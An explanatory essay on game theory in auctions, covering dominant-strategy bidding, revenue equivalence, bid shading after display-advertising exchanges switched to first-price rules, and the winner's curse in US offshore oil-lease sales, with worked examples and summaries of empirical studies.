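# Game theory in repeated auctions and market design: where it works in practice, and why

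## Auctions as games: the ideas the rest depends on

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the best choice for one person depends on what other people choose. An auction is one of the simplest examples. Whether a bidder wins, and often how much the winner pays, depends on the rivals' bids, so bidders need some idea of what the others will do to bid sensibly. Governments use auctions to sell oil leases, timber, radio frequencies and public debt, and to award building contracts. The Aalsmeer market in the Netherlands auctions around 20 million flowers a day, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020). Many websites sell their advertising space in a separate auction each time somebody opens a page.

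Most of these auctions recur, often with the same bidders and rules. Economists often cite them as the place where game theory has proved useful in practice. To judge whether auctions deserve that reputation, and to explain why the theory should do better here than elsewhere, we first need some definitions.

William Vickrey gave the first analysis of auctions as games in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961). Robert Wilson of Stanford came to the subject through a case study of offshore oil leases, where no bidder knows how much oil is in the ground. In 1982, Wilson's student Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber built a model that covered both Vickrey's case and Wilson's. Wilson and Milgrom went on to help design the auctions in which the US government began selling radio spectrum in 1994, and they won the Nobel prize in economics in 2020. *Discovering Auctions* (Teytelboym,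 Li and colleagues, 2021) describes this history as a long back-and-forth between theory and practice.

### The rules, the bidders and what they know

A game consists of players, the moves open to them, what each knows, and the payoff each receives from every combination of moves. An auctioneer puts most of this in writing: who may bid, how they may bid, who wins, and what the winner pays. A winner who values the item at v and pays p gains v − p, and a loser gains nothing.

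Each bidder in an auction has private information that the written rules don't specify, typically what the item is worth to that bidder. A strategy is therefore a rule that gives a bid for every value the bidder might have, rather than a single bid. Rivals have to reason about this rule because they cannot see the value.

Auctions are among the few economic interactions with a well-defined set of strategies. In *What's wrong with game theory* (2005), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, an economist argues that most interactions lack one, and that the equilibrium theorists find depends on the set they assume. Wilson (2021), in *Strategic Analysis of Auctions*, points out that researchers can test auction models against data because the rules and the participants' objectives are clear.

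Most of the theory builds on two sealed-bid formats. In both, the highest bidder wins, paying their own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. An auction with rising bids works much like a second-price auction when bidders know their own values, because bidding stops once the bidder with the second-highest value drops out, and the winner pays roughly that value. The Dutch flower auction, in which the price falls until somebody stops the clock, is equivalent to a first-price auction because each bidder chooses a price at which to stop it, and the first to do so pays that price.

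Auctions also differ in what the bidders know. An item has a private value when each bidder knows what it is worth to them, and rivals' information would not change it. An advertiser who knows what a new customer brings in comes close to this. An item has a common value when it is worth about the same to every bidder but each can only estimate that worth, as with an oil tract. Common values make bidding harder, because the winner tends to be whoever overestimated most (the winner's curse). Most real sales mix the two. Someone buying a painting cares how much they like it and what others would pay for it later.

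A best response is the bid that earns a bidder the most, given how the others bid. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so no bidder gains by changing strategy alone. A dominant strategy is at least as good as any other, whatever the rivals do. A bidder who has one can use it without predicting the rivals' bids, which a bidder must do correctly to play a Nash equilibrium.

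### Second-price auctions: bid what the item is worth

With private values, bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction. Suppose the item is worth 10 to a bidder, who considers bidding 8 instead. If the highest rival bid is below 8, the bidder wins and pays the same price either way. If it is above 10, the bidder loses either way. The choice matters only when the highest rival bid is between 8 and 10. If it is 9, for example, bidding 8 means missing a profit of 1.

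Now suppose the bidder considers bidding 12. Again most cases come out the same, but if the highest rival bid is 11, the bidder wins and pays 11 for something worth 10. A bid above 10 can therefore only add purchases made at a loss, just as a bid below 10 can only lose profitable ones. Klemperer's *A Survey of Auction Theory* (2004) sets out the same comparison in general form. The result holds because a bidder's own bid decides whether they win but not what they pay. Vickrey also tried charging the third-highest bid and found that bidders would then want to bid above their values.

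The argument assumes an honest seller and bidders who don't collude. Vickrey worried about a "shill" who places a fake bid just under the top one. *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) recounts how, decades later, advertisers came to suspect that sellers were setting minimum prices just below the highest bid after the bids were in. A second-price auction run that way is effectively a first-price auction, in which bidding one's value is a mistake. People also miss the dominant strategy when there is one. In laboratory experiments that the Academy cites, subjects found it more easily with rising bids than with sealed ones, though the two formats are equivalent in theory.

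### First-price auctions: bid less, but how much less?

In a first-price auction, anyone who bids their full value makes no profit even when they win. To profit, they have to shade, which means bidding below their value. A lower bid earns more from each win but wins less often.

Vickrey's simplest case shows how to strike the balance. Take two bidders, A and B, whose values are independent and uniform on 0 to 1, meaning that every number in that range is equally likely. Each knows their own value but only the range of the other's. Suppose B bids some fraction k of their value. If A bids b, A wins whenever k times B's value is below b, and this happens with probability b/k. (A bid of k always wins, so A never needs to go higher.) If A's value is v, A's expected profit is

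(v − b) × b/k.

The k only scales the result, so A wants to make (v − b) × b as large as possible. The two factors add up to v, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so b = v/2. If B bids half of their value, A's best response is to bid half too, and the same goes for B, so both bidding half is a Nash equilibrium. With N bidders the equilibrium bid is (N − 1)/N of one's value, so with ten bidders each bids nine tenths of their value and the winner keeps one tenth.

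Bidding half one's value is good advice only if rivals bid roughly as the equilibrium requires, so it is not a dominant strategy. Against a rival who always bids 0.1, a bidder with a value of 0.8 should bid slightly more than 0.1, not 0.4. Vickrey recognized this and suggested that bidders might learn how others bid from watching many rounds, from similar situations, or from reading an analysis like his.

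### Revenue equivalence

In the two-bidder example, the seller earns the same on average whether the winner pays the highest bid or the second-highest. Two random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into three pieces that are equal on average, so the lower value averages 1/3 and the higher one 2/3. In the second-price auction, both bidders bid their values and the seller receives the lower one, which averages 1/3. In the first-price auction, both bid half their values, so the seller receives half of the higher one, which also averages 1/3. With N bidders, both formats bring in (N − 1)/(N + 1) on average.

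This is true only on average. If the values are 0.9 and 0.3, the first-price auction brings in 0.45 and the second-price auction 0.30. If they are 0.6 and 0.5, the first-price auction brings in 0.30 and the second-price auction 0.50. Vickrey calculated that second-price revenue has a higher variance, four times as high with two bidders, so a risk-averse seller has a reason to choose the first-price format.

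In 1981 Roger Myerson, and separately John Riley and William Samuelson, showed that the coincidence is general. Their revenue equivalence theorem, as Klemperer states it, assumes a fixed number of risk-neutral bidders (they care only about average profit) whose private information is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Under these assumptions, any two auction formats give the seller the same expected revenue if, in equilibrium, the bidder with the highest draw always wins and a bidder with the lowest possible draw expects no profit.

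*Auction Research Evolving* (Milgrom, 2021) gives a short proof for private values. If a bidder's value rises by a tiny amount, their expected profit rises by that amount times their chance of winning, because the gain from also adjusting the bid is negligible. The expected profit of a bidder with value v is therefore the sum of the winning chances at every value from 0 up to v. Those chances depend only on who wins, and in both first-price and second-price auctions that is the person with the highest value. Each bidder therefore expects the same profit in either auction, and the seller, who gets the rest, expects the same revenue. In the two-bidder example the sum is v²/2. This matches both auctions, since the bidder wins with probability v and, when they win, gains v/2 in the first-price auction and v/2 on average in the second-price auction.

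The seller's revenue depends on the assumptions about bidders. Bidders who dislike risk bid closer to their values in first-price auctions, which raises revenue. Milgrom and Weber found that when one bidder's high estimate makes high estimates by the others more likely, rising-bid auctions earn the seller at least as much as second-price auctions, which earn at least as much as first-price auctions. When bidders' values follow different distributions, either the first-price or the second-price format can earn more. Vickrey solved a case in which one bidder's value is uniform on 0 to 1 and the other's is a fixed number known to both. The first-price format earned more than the second-price format when that number was above about 0.43 and less when it was below.

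Because its conditions are so strict, the theorem has not described actual auctions very well. The Academy's review cites one early study that found higher revenue from sealed bids in US Forest Service timber sales, though on weak evidence, and others that found no significant difference. The equivalence failed in laboratory tests with private values. Milgrom accepts that the assumptions are unrealistic but defends them as a way to see more clearly, provided that designers then adapt their rules to the particular market. The theorem is most useful as a checklist of assumptions, so a seller who expects one format to earn more should be able to name the assumption that fails. The theorem does not determine how high to set the reserve price, the lowest price at which the seller will sell.

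### What repetition adds

When the same bidders meet in a series of auctions, game theorists call each auction the stage game and the whole series the repeated game. A strategy for the repeated game can make today's bid depend on everything that happened before.

Repetition gives bidders data. The first-price formula assumes that each bidder knows the distribution of the rivals' values, which is a strong assumption in a one-off sale. After a thousand similar sales, a bidder can estimate from past prices how often a given bid would win. Bidders who keep overpaying can notice and bid less. The seller can also change the rules between rounds. Bidders may learn not to compete hard against each other, because anyone who starts bidding aggressively can expect retaliation in later auctions. Crooked Timber sums up the folk theorem as the result that roughly anything can happen in an infinitely repeated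 game.

The study by Goke and colleagues, revised in 2026, illustrates both feedback and a change of rules. Exchanges for display advertising traditionally used second-price auctions. Between 2017 and 2020, four groups of publishers on one large exchange, Xandr, switched to first-price auctions at different dates, and the researchers compared each group with publishers that had not switched. The average price jumped by 25% to 70%. After the later switches the increase tended to fade, over 30 to 60 days in the basic estimates. Prices would have settled at once if all the bidders had moved straight to the new equilibrium.

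This probably happened because many bidders kept bidding close to their values at first and then learned to shade. In the two-bidder example, the average price doubles from 1/3 to 2/3 if neither bidder adjusts to the switch. In three of the four switches, prices rose less for advertisers who used the exchange's own bidding software than for the rest, which suggests that the software shaded better.

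The researchers had daily totals, not individual bids, so they had to infer the shading. Their estimate of how far prices fell back depends on the statistical method, and the last switch showed no significant jump under their alternative method. But a separate study by Alcobendas and Zeithammer, which used individual bids for a single publisher, also found slow adjustment. About half of the advertisements it covered still had too little shading three months after the switch. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) mentions exchanges that reported significant losses after switching, and bidders there also took time to adapt. This slow adjustment fits the Academy's reading of the laboratory evidence, that equilibrium theory mainly describes players who have had a chance to learn or to coordinate their expectations in some other way.

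### What "useful" means

Hortaçsu and Perrigne (2021), in *Empirical Perspectives on Auctions*, call the study of auctions one of the most successful applications of microeconomic theory. In Roell's interview *The best books on Game Theory*, the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein says he has never seen a game theorist use the theory to give better advice than a layman could. Both could be right, because Rubinstein is talking about advice, while Hortaçsu and Perrigne are mostly describing how well the models capture behaviour. They concede that theory often cannot settle practical questions, such as which format a government should use to sell its debt.

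Game theory is useful to a bidder who earns more by following its advice than they otherwise would. It is useful to a seller who gets a better sale by following it, which may mean more revenue or that the item goes to whoever values it most. It is useful to an observer when a forecast based on it comes true.

A theory can pass one of these tests and fail another. If everybody already bids at equilibrium, the theory's forecast is right but its advice can't improve anyone's bidding. Just after a change of rules, the forecast may be badly wrong and the advice very useful. In the two-bidder example, someone who keeps bidding their full value after a switch to first-price earns nothing, while someone who halves their bid against a rival who has not adjusted earns 1/12 per auction on average. A publisher who looked only at the first weeks after the switch could easily have wrongly concluded that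 first-price auctions permanently raise prices.

Much empirical work on auctions assumes that bidders are in equilibrium and infers from their bids the values that would justify them. A model fitted this way will usually match the bids it was fitted to, so a good match is only weak evidence that bidders really think like that. A harder test is to predict something the researcher did not use to fit the model, such as prices under new rules or the amount of oil a tract turned out to hold.

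## How a bidder turns past prices into a bid

A bidder who has seen the prices in many similar first-price auctions can choose a bid by estimating how often each possible bid would have beaten the rivals, without working out an equilibrium.

### The formula

Call that chance G(b): the probability that the highest rival bid is below b. A bidder with a private value v who bids b gains v − b with probability G(b), so the expected profit is

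(v − b) × G(b).

Suppose the bidder raises the bid by one cent. The extra cent is a cost in every auction the bidder would have won anyway, which is a share G(b) of them. In return the bidder wins a few more auctions, those where the highest rival bid lay within that cent, and gains about v − b from each. Write g(b) for the density of G, meaning the chance, per unit of money, that the highest rival bid falls right around b. At the best bid the cost and the gain balance, so G(b) = (v − b) × g(b), which rearranges to

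b = v − G(b)/g(b).

The fraction is the amount of shading. It is large for someone who already wins often, because raising the bid means paying more in many auctions. It is small when many rival bids are close to b, because a slightly higher bid beats many of them. Since b appears on both sides, the formula is a condition that the best bid has to meet. In practice a bidder can skip it, calculate (v − b) × G(b) for every possible bid and pick the bid that gives the largest result.

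The formula gives the equilibrium bid when the rivals play the equilibrium. In Vickrey's two-bidder case, the rival's bid is uniform on 0 to 1/2, so G(b) = 2b and g(b) = 2, and the formula gives b = v/2, as before. It gives the same bid if the rival bids that way out of habit or by mistake.

Suppose a bidder values the item at 80 and knows from past auctions that the highest rival bid is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100. Then G(b) = b/100 and G(b)/g(b) = b, so the best bid solves b = 80 − b, which gives 40.

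| Bid | Chance of winning | Profit from a win | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 60 | 12 |
| 30 | 30% | 50 | 15 |
| 40 | 40% | 40 | 16 |
| 50 | 50% | 30 | 15 |
| 60 | 60% | 20 | 12 |
| 80 | 80% | 0 | 0 |

Repetition can also lower the value a bidder should use in the formula. If a bidder wants only one unit and expects a profit of 16 from trying again tomorrow, winning today means giving up that 16. The bidder should therefore treat an item worth 80 as if it were worth 64, and bid 32.

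### Why small mistakes are cheap

The profit curve is nearly flat around the best bid. In the example, expected profit is 16 − (b − 40)²/100, so missing the best bid by 5 costs 0.25, missing it by 10 costs 1, and missing it by 20 costs 4. Any smooth curve has zero slope at its top, so a small step to either side changes the height very little.

This is why the advice still works when the bidder's estimate of G is poor. Suppose the bidder has seen only ten auctions, in which the highest rival bids were 11, 24, 35, 41, 48, 50, 53, 71, 86 and 97. A bid just above 53 would have won seven of them, for an average profit of 27 × 0.7 = 18.9, and no other bid would have done better. If rival bids are really uniform on 0 to 100, a bid of 53 earns 14.3 on average. The bidder has missed the best bid by 13 and still gets about nine tenths of the available profit. (They would also be disappointed, having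 expected 18.9. Picking the bid that did best in a short record tends to make it look better than it is.)

Small bidding errors reduce profit more when rival bids bunch together. If the highest rival bid is nearly always 50, a bid of 49 earns almost nothing and a bid of 51 earns about 29, so bidding slightly too high is much safer than bidding slightly too low. Even a flat profit curve is flat only near its peak, so larger errors still reduce profit.

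These mistakes affect sellers more than bidders, so bidders have only a weak reason to correct them. If the bidder in the example bids 50 instead of 40, they lose 1 per auction on average, but the seller's average revenue rises from 58 to 62.5.

### From bids back to values

Economists who study auctions have the opposite problem. They can see the bids and want to know the values, usually to calculate what would have happened under other rules. For this they turn the formula around:

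v = b + G(b)/g(b).

If the highest rival bid is uniform on 0 to 100 and a bidder bids 40, the bidder's implied value is 40 + 40 = 80. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000) showed in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions* that, if values are private and independent, researchers can recover the whole distribution of values from the bids and the number of bidders without assuming its shape.

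Caltech's *Lecture notes* set out the procedure. The researcher collects the bids from many auctions with the same number of bidders, N. From these they estimate H(b), the share of bids below b, and its density h(b), which is essentially a smoothed histogram. If the bidders are alike, the chance of beating all N − 1 rivals is H(b) multiplied by itself N − 1 times, and the formula becomes

v = b + H(b) / ((N − 1) × h(b)).

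Applying this to every bid gives a list of estimated values. The method works even if the auctioneer publishes only the winning bids. With two bidders, for example, if the winning bid is below 40 in 16% of auctions, each bidder must bid below 40 in 40% of them, because 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

The calculation can't distinguish private values from common ones, because a private-value model and a common-value model can explain correlated bids equally well, as Jean-Jacques Laffont and Quang Vuong showed in 1996. The calculation also assumes that every bidder plays a best response. Nobody can check the results in the field, because only the bidders know their own values.

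In a laboratory the experimenter assigns the bidders' values, so estimates of those values can be checked. In *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, Bajari and Hortaçsu (2003) estimated values from the bids in first-price experiments that Dyer, Kagel and Levin ran in 1989, then compared the estimates with the true values. They tried four models of how people bid. In the first, bidders play the equilibrium and care only about average profit. In the second, they play the equilibrium but dislike risk. In the third, they estimate their chances of winning from rivals' earlier bids, which the experimenters announced after each auction, and bid accordingly. In the fourth, they make random errors, and errors that lose more money are rarer.

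People in these experiments tend to bid more than the first model predicts, which distorts the estimates of their values. The distortion can be large even when overbidding loses the bidder little, because expected profit changes slowly near the best bid. Somebody with a value of 80 who bids 50 instead of 40 loses only 1 in expected profit, but the formula estimates their value as 50 + 50 = 100, which is 20 too high.

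One repair is to assume the bidder is risk-averse, so that a profit of x is worth x^θ to them, with θ below 1. The formula then becomes v = b + θ × G(b)/g(b). With θ = 0.6, a bid of 50 in the example is no longer a mistake and implies a value of 50 + 30 = 80.

The 2003 draft and the article that Bajari and Hortaçsu published in 2005 recommend different adjustments. In the draft, the simplest model came quite close to the true values once the researchers estimated a separate bid distribution for each bidder, an improvement they say they discovered by accident. The article instead singled out the model with risk-averse bidders as the one that gave reasonable estimates. Both versions suggest that the reversed formula can work with some adjustment, but the researchers could tell which adjustment helped because they had the true values for comparison, which field data do not include.

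### Display advertising changes its rules

The largest field test of shading came when display advertising exchanges moved from second-price to first-price auctions. Advertisers usually hire buying platforms to choose among millions of slots and bid on their behalf.

One explanation for the move to first-price auctions is header bidding, in which a publisher offers the same slot to several exchanges at once and takes the highest price. This put second-price exchanges at a disadvantage. If the two highest bids are 10 and 4 on one exchange, and 6 and 5 on another, second-price rules lead the first exchange to offer the publisher 4 and the second to offer 5. The first loses the sale even though it has a bidder willing to pay 10. Another reason, according to *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, was advertisers' distrust of the sellers' price floors. Google announced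 in March 2019 that it would switch too, according to Goke and colleagues, and did so later that year.

Goke and colleagues interpreted the fading of the price jumps on Xandr as a sign that bidders had gradually learned to shade. Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023), in *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, tested this explanation on a different, unnamed platform that switched in early 2019. A large website's total revenue and prices again rose, then returned to normal after about five weeks. But individual bids fit the explanation much less well than these totals did.

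They followed 11 advertisements from four major buying platforms, from one month before the switch to three months after it, for a total of 19 million bids. Each advertisement ran in the same position on the same website throughout, so its value to the advertiser probably changed little. After the switch, bids fell by only about 5% on average, and the prices these advertisers paid rose by about 35%.

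To judge whether a bid was too high, Alcobendas and Zeithammer assumed only that each bidder preferred their bid to any lower one. This is enough to put a floor under the bidder's value. In the example with rival bids uniform on 0 to 100, somebody who prefers a bid of 50 to a bid of 40 must have a value x for which

0.5 × (x − 50) ≥ 0.4 × (x − 40),

which means that x is at least 90. If the same bidder bid 80 for the same slot under second-price rules, where the bid should equal the value, then 50 is too much. The researchers estimated the chances of winning separately for each bid. For a bid of 50 cents (per thousand views) at 5 pm one day, they took the 476 auctions within two hours in which the same platform had bid within 10 cents of that amount for the same advertisement, and looked at the highest competing bid in each.

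On average, the floors were about 30% above the value of the same advertisement before the switch, and they showed no downward trend over three months. A stricter test used the highest weekly average bid before the switch as the true value. Under that test, five of the 11 floors were at least 10% too high throughout.

The flat profit curve doesn't justify a cut of only 5%. In the example, a bidder with a value of 80 who shades by 5% bids 76 and earns about 3, less than a fifth of the 16 that the best bid would earn. Alcobendas and Zeithammer couldn't establish why the platforms cut bids by so little. They ruled out a general rise in advertisers' values, because bids showed no upward trend after the switch, and suggested that the platforms may not have been paying attention to these long-running advertisements.

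The study has two weaknesses. It uses long-running advertisements from large bidders, which aren't typical of the market, as the researchers point out. It also treats bids before the switch as true values. If advertisers were already bidding below their values because they distrusted the old auctions, the method exaggerates how much they overbid afterwards.

If the result holds, average prices can return to their old level while many bidders are still overpaying, so that return is not good evidence that every bidder had learned how to bid under the new rules. Other bidders may have shaded their bids more or moved their spending to other websites. Most of the 11 advertisements won more slots after the switch than before, in some months more than twice as many, as we would expect if competition had weakened.

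### What bid-shading software does

Buying platforms had offered automatic bid shading since 2017, according to Digiday's *Bid shading is losing favor with wary advertisers*. The software takes the bid an advertiser would have made in a second-price auction and calculates a lower one, between the first and second price. The advertiser can still state what a slot is worth and leave the shading to the platform. Digiday also reported that some advertisers had begun to question whether the service was legitimate.

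*Bid Shading by Auction Clearing Price Prediction and Fast Surplus Maximization Search* (2020) describes an algorithm that a large online advertising company was using at the time to solve the same problem as the formula. The algorithm estimates G with a modified form of logistic regression, a standard way to predict the probability of a yes-or-no event, in this case winning. It then chooses the bid with the highest expected profit. The company picked a form of the regression that makes this step fast, because the bid has to go out while the page is loading.

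Shading in general reduced the price per advertisement shown to about 55% of the price without shading. The new algorithm earned advertisers 7% more profit than the benchmark methods did. The 55% figure overstates the benefit of shading because a bidder who shades also wins fewer auctions, so it isn't directly comparable with the 7%. Still, both results are consistent with a flat curve, where most of the gain comes from shading by roughly the right amount and a better estimate of G adds a little more, though an extra 7% is still worthwhile for a company that bids billions of times.

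### Where the formula runs into trouble

The formula assumes that the bidder knows their own value and can afford to pay each time they win. Uncertain values need a correction, and a budget changes the problem. The formula also requires data on rival bids, which bidders often don't have. Bajari and Hortaçsu note that many procurement agencies announce only the winning bid or a rough summary, because detailed information makes collusion easier. Some auctioneers tell bidders only whether they have won.

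A bidder in that position can be misled by a record of how often their own bids of each size have won. In Alcobendas and Zeithammer's data, bidders tended to want the same slots, so one platform's low bids were mostly for slots that nobody else wanted much either, and those bids won fairly often. A bidder relying on that record would bid low on the good slots too, and would lose them. To find out what a lower bid would do, a bidder has to try different bids on similar slots, which costs some profit.

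A deeper problem is that the formula takes G as fixed, although today's bid can change what the bidder faces tomorrow. Rivals who also study past prices will respond, and if they all keep adjusting to each other's last move, bids may never settle, as happened on the search engine Overture, where bids moved in cycles. The seller may respond too. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2021) points out that a few buying platforms meet the same seller billions of times, and that the seller uses their past bids to choose future rules and prices. A platform may then do better by bidding below the formula's bid, so that it appears to value the items less. The formula finds the best bid for a single auction in a long series, so it is most reliable for a bidder too small for anyone to react to.

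Theorists also worry that an equilibrium may be too hard to compute. *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that when bidders' values are correlated, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a generally fast way to find it. The result holds even if the auction allows only three different bids. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives fast algorithms for the case where all the values come independently from the same distribution. The case in between, with independent values from different distributions, is still open.

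These hardness results matter to anyone who predicts that a market will reach equilibrium, because if no computer can find the equilibrium in a reasonable time, bidders may not find it either. However, the proofs concern worst cases that researchers construct for the purpose, and ordinary auctions may be much easier. The results matter much less to someone who has to bid tomorrow and has a record of past prices, since comparing a hundred possible bids takes only a hundred multiplications.

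## Bidding when nobody knows the value: oil leases and the winner's curse

An oil company bidding for a stretch of seabed has only a rough estimate of what lies beneath it. If it plugs that estimate into the private-value formula, it tends to bid too much.

### Why the highest bidder has usually guessed too high

Suppose a tract is worth the same amount, V, to every company. Each company's estimate is off by up to 10 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. The estimates are right on average, but if the companies all bid in the same way, the company with the highest estimate wins, and that estimate is usually too high.

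With n companies, the errors divide the range from −10 to 10 into n + 1 gaps that are equal on average. The highest error therefore averages 10 − 20/(n + 1), which is the same as

10(n − 1)/(n + 1).

If each company's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere within 10 units of a lease's true value, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 3.3 units with two bidders, 6 with four and 8.2 with ten. A company has to bid this far below its estimate just to break even on average, so more rivals can call for a more cautious bid. With private values, more rivals are a reason to bid closer to one's value.

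To make a profit, companies have to cut their bids further. If they know nothing about V beyond their own estimates, the equilibrium in this example is for each to bid 10 below its estimate, however many rivals it has. Its bid is then equally likely to be any amount from V − 20 to V. Cutting by a different amount while its rivals cut by 10 would lower its average profit. If it cut by only 7, its bids would run from V − 17 to V + 3. It would give up some very low bids, which occasionally win at a large profit, and add some bids above V, which always win and always lose money. If it cut by 13, it would give up bids just below V, which usually win at a small profit, and add bids so low that they never win.

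| Bidders | Winner's average overestimate | Winner's average profit if all cut by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 1.8 |

Economists use the term "winner's curse" in two ways (Kagel 2003, *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*). Many theorists mean the winner's overestimate of the value, which arises even when every bidder allows for it. Others mean the losses of bidders who fail to allow for it.

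### Atlantic's expensive success

In 1967 Wilson modelled an auction in which one bidder knows more than the others, and in 1969 he modelled one in which all bidders have equally good estimates of a common value. The later paper led to work for a timber company and then for the US Department of the Interior, which ran the offshore sales. Wilson recalls that the people making the decisions were often more interested in "bidding to win" than in improving their valuations.

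Meanwhile, Atlantic Refining was learning the same lesson from its own mistakes. *Bidding Science Saved*, an article in the petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer, gives the account of Ed Capen, who worked there. In the early 1960s the company won nearly everything it bid on at a sale in the Gulf of Mexico, and paying for it strained the budget for a couple of years. Management asked the research department for help. At the next sale, the researcher Bill Campbell cut the bids by about 30%, and Atlantic bought nothing. Campbell did not know that the geologists had also lowered their estimated chances of finding oil and that the geophysicists had shrunk their targets.

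Campbell and Robert Clapp then simulated the bidding process 20,000 times to find a better strategy, and Capen put it into practice from 1967. The strategy was to bid roughly 30% of the estimated value, adjusted for the competition and the uncertainty. They set the bid as a percentage of the estimate because they assumed that errors in oil estimates multiply the true value instead of adding to it.

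Capen, Clapp and Campbell published the argument in 1971 in a paper that introduced the term "winner's curse". By then their employer had become Atlantic Richfield. In 1975, *On Competitive Bidding* put their hypothesis into a mathematical model and found that it held much more generally.

Capen remembered the strategy saving about $300 million at one sale. That figure is from memory, and a lower bid saves money only if the company still wins the tract or the tract was not worth the higher price. Publishing the advice was also in the company's interest. If every company bid less, the whole industry would gain at the government's expense, and a vice president at Atlantic recognized the plan as "legalized collusion". Kagel mentions the same suspicion among economists, that complaints about the winner's curse could be a way to get rivals to lower their bids. But Atlantic started using the strategy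 four years before it published the paper and kept using it for about three decades, so the advice was probably not just a ploy.

### Tracts next to a known deposit

The US government leases the seabed more than three miles from the coast in sealed-bid, first-price auctions. The winner pays its bid up front and, in the sales described here, a sixth of any later revenue as a royalty. Most sales are of "wildcat" tracts, in areas where nobody has drilled. Companies may survey these tracts with sound waves before bidding but may not drill them. "Drainage" tracts lie next to a tract where somebody has already found oil or gas. Companies with leases next door, called neighbours, know more about a drainage tract than other bidders do because they have information from their own wells.

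*An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information* (Hendricks and Porter, 1988) compared the two kinds of tract off Louisiana and Texas, using sales up to 1969. Amounts are averages per tract in millions of 1972 dollars.

| | Wildcat | Drainage |
|---|---|---|
| Tracts sold | 1,056 | 144 |
| Bidders per tract | 3.46 | 2.73 |
| Value after drilling costs | 5.27 | 13.51 |
| Winning bid | 2.67 | 5.76 |
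| Profit after bid and royalty | 1.22 | 4.63 |

Drainage tracts were safer and nearly four times as profitable, yet fewer companies bid for them. The winner's curse explains why. An outsider that outbids a neighbour, who knows more about the tract, may have bid too much.

Suppose a tract's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100. One neighbour knows the value, and the outsiders know only the range. In equilibrium the neighbour bids half the value. An outsider who bids 30 then wins only if the tract is worth less than 60, so it pays 30 for something worth 30 on average. Any other bid up to 50 also earns zero profit on average. But the outsiders can't all stay away, because the neighbour would then bid almost nothing and one of them could profitably outbid it. They have to bid often and unpredictably enough to keep the neighbour's bids up. If their highest bid is uniformly distributed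 between 0 and 50, the neighbour does best by bidding half the value.

Hendricks and Porter tested this theory on the 114 drainage tracts that lay next to earlier federal leases. Outsiders bid on 68% of them and made roughly zero profit on average, as predicted. They lost money on tracts where no neighbour bid and made money where a neighbour bid and lost. Neighbours won 62% of the tracts they bid on and kept about 44% of the value, compared with 23% for the average winner of a wildcat tract. Neighbours' bids rose with what the tract later earned and did not depend on how many outsiders were bidding, both as the theory predicts.

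Other results fit the theory less well. In theory, neighbours should often bid exactly the reserve price, but they didn't, perhaps because they feared the government would reject such a low bid. On 74 tracts, more than one company was a neighbour. Competition between equally well-informed neighbours should have reduced their profits, but it didn't, so they may have coordinated their bids.

Hendricks and Porter also concluded that outsiders had no useful private information, because adding their bids did not significantly improve predictions of a tract's profit. But they seem to have used the wrong threshold. They compared a test statistic of 3.22 with 3.71, while the standard 5% threshold for that test is about 2.2. The outsiders probably had some useful information, though evidently not enough to earn much from it.

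### Checking bids against the oil that came out

Wildcat tracts test the basic form of the winner's curse, in which no bidder has better information than the others. Before a sale, about six companies would typically share a $12 million survey of some 50 blocks. Each then interpreted the data separately and rejected at least half of the blocks. The companies' opinions differed a lot, and the second-highest bid on a tract averaged only about 56% of the highest.

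Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, studied the 1,260 wildcat tracts that received bids in nine sales from 1954 to 1970. They estimated each tract's value from production records up to 1991. They focused on the 12 companies and consortia that bid most often, which made about 80% of the bids. For each tract, they counted the potential bidders, meaning the large companies that bid on it or nearby, and separated tracts with six or fewer from those with seven or more.

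One study measured the curse by comparing the average value of all tracts that received a given bid with the average value of those won at that bid. The won tracts were worth less, by an average of $2.73 million where there were few potential bidders and $6.13 million where there were many (in 1982 dollars). The companies seem to have allowed for this. The average winning bid was $6.2 million for a tract worth $10.5 million, which left $4.3 million before the cost of surveys. Profits were also about the same whether there were few or many potential bidders, although companies that ignored the curse should have done much worse where there were many.

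A profitable bid isn't necessarily the best one possible, so Hendricks and colleagues also ran a harder test. Bidding slightly more changes who wins only when the best rival bid is almost equal to one's own, so a company should consider what a tract is worth, on average, in those near-ties. If it bids optimally, this average equals b + G(b)/g(b), the expression that gives a bidder's value in a private-value auction. The researchers could calculate the average from the oil and gas that the tracts produced, and the expression from the bids.

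On the crowded tracts the two sides agreed for most bids, with some disagreement below $500,000 and above $10 million. On the less crowded tracts they disagreed at higher bids, where companies bid as if the tracts were worth more than they were. For both groups, the data rejected a model in which companies predict their rivals' bids correctly but ignore that winning is bad news about a tract's value. Texaco, a large company, did much worse than the rest. It bid more than the average value of the tracts it bid on, even before any allowance for the winner's curse.

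The test depends on the tracts having a common value. If the values were private, the same bids would imply profits of around $20 million per tract, which is hard to believe when preparing a bid cost only several hundred thousand dollars. The estimates of the tracts' value are less certain. Oil prices rose sharply after 1973, and companies may have kept pumping for longer than they expected when they bid. That would make the tracts look more valuable, and the bids more cautious, than they really were.

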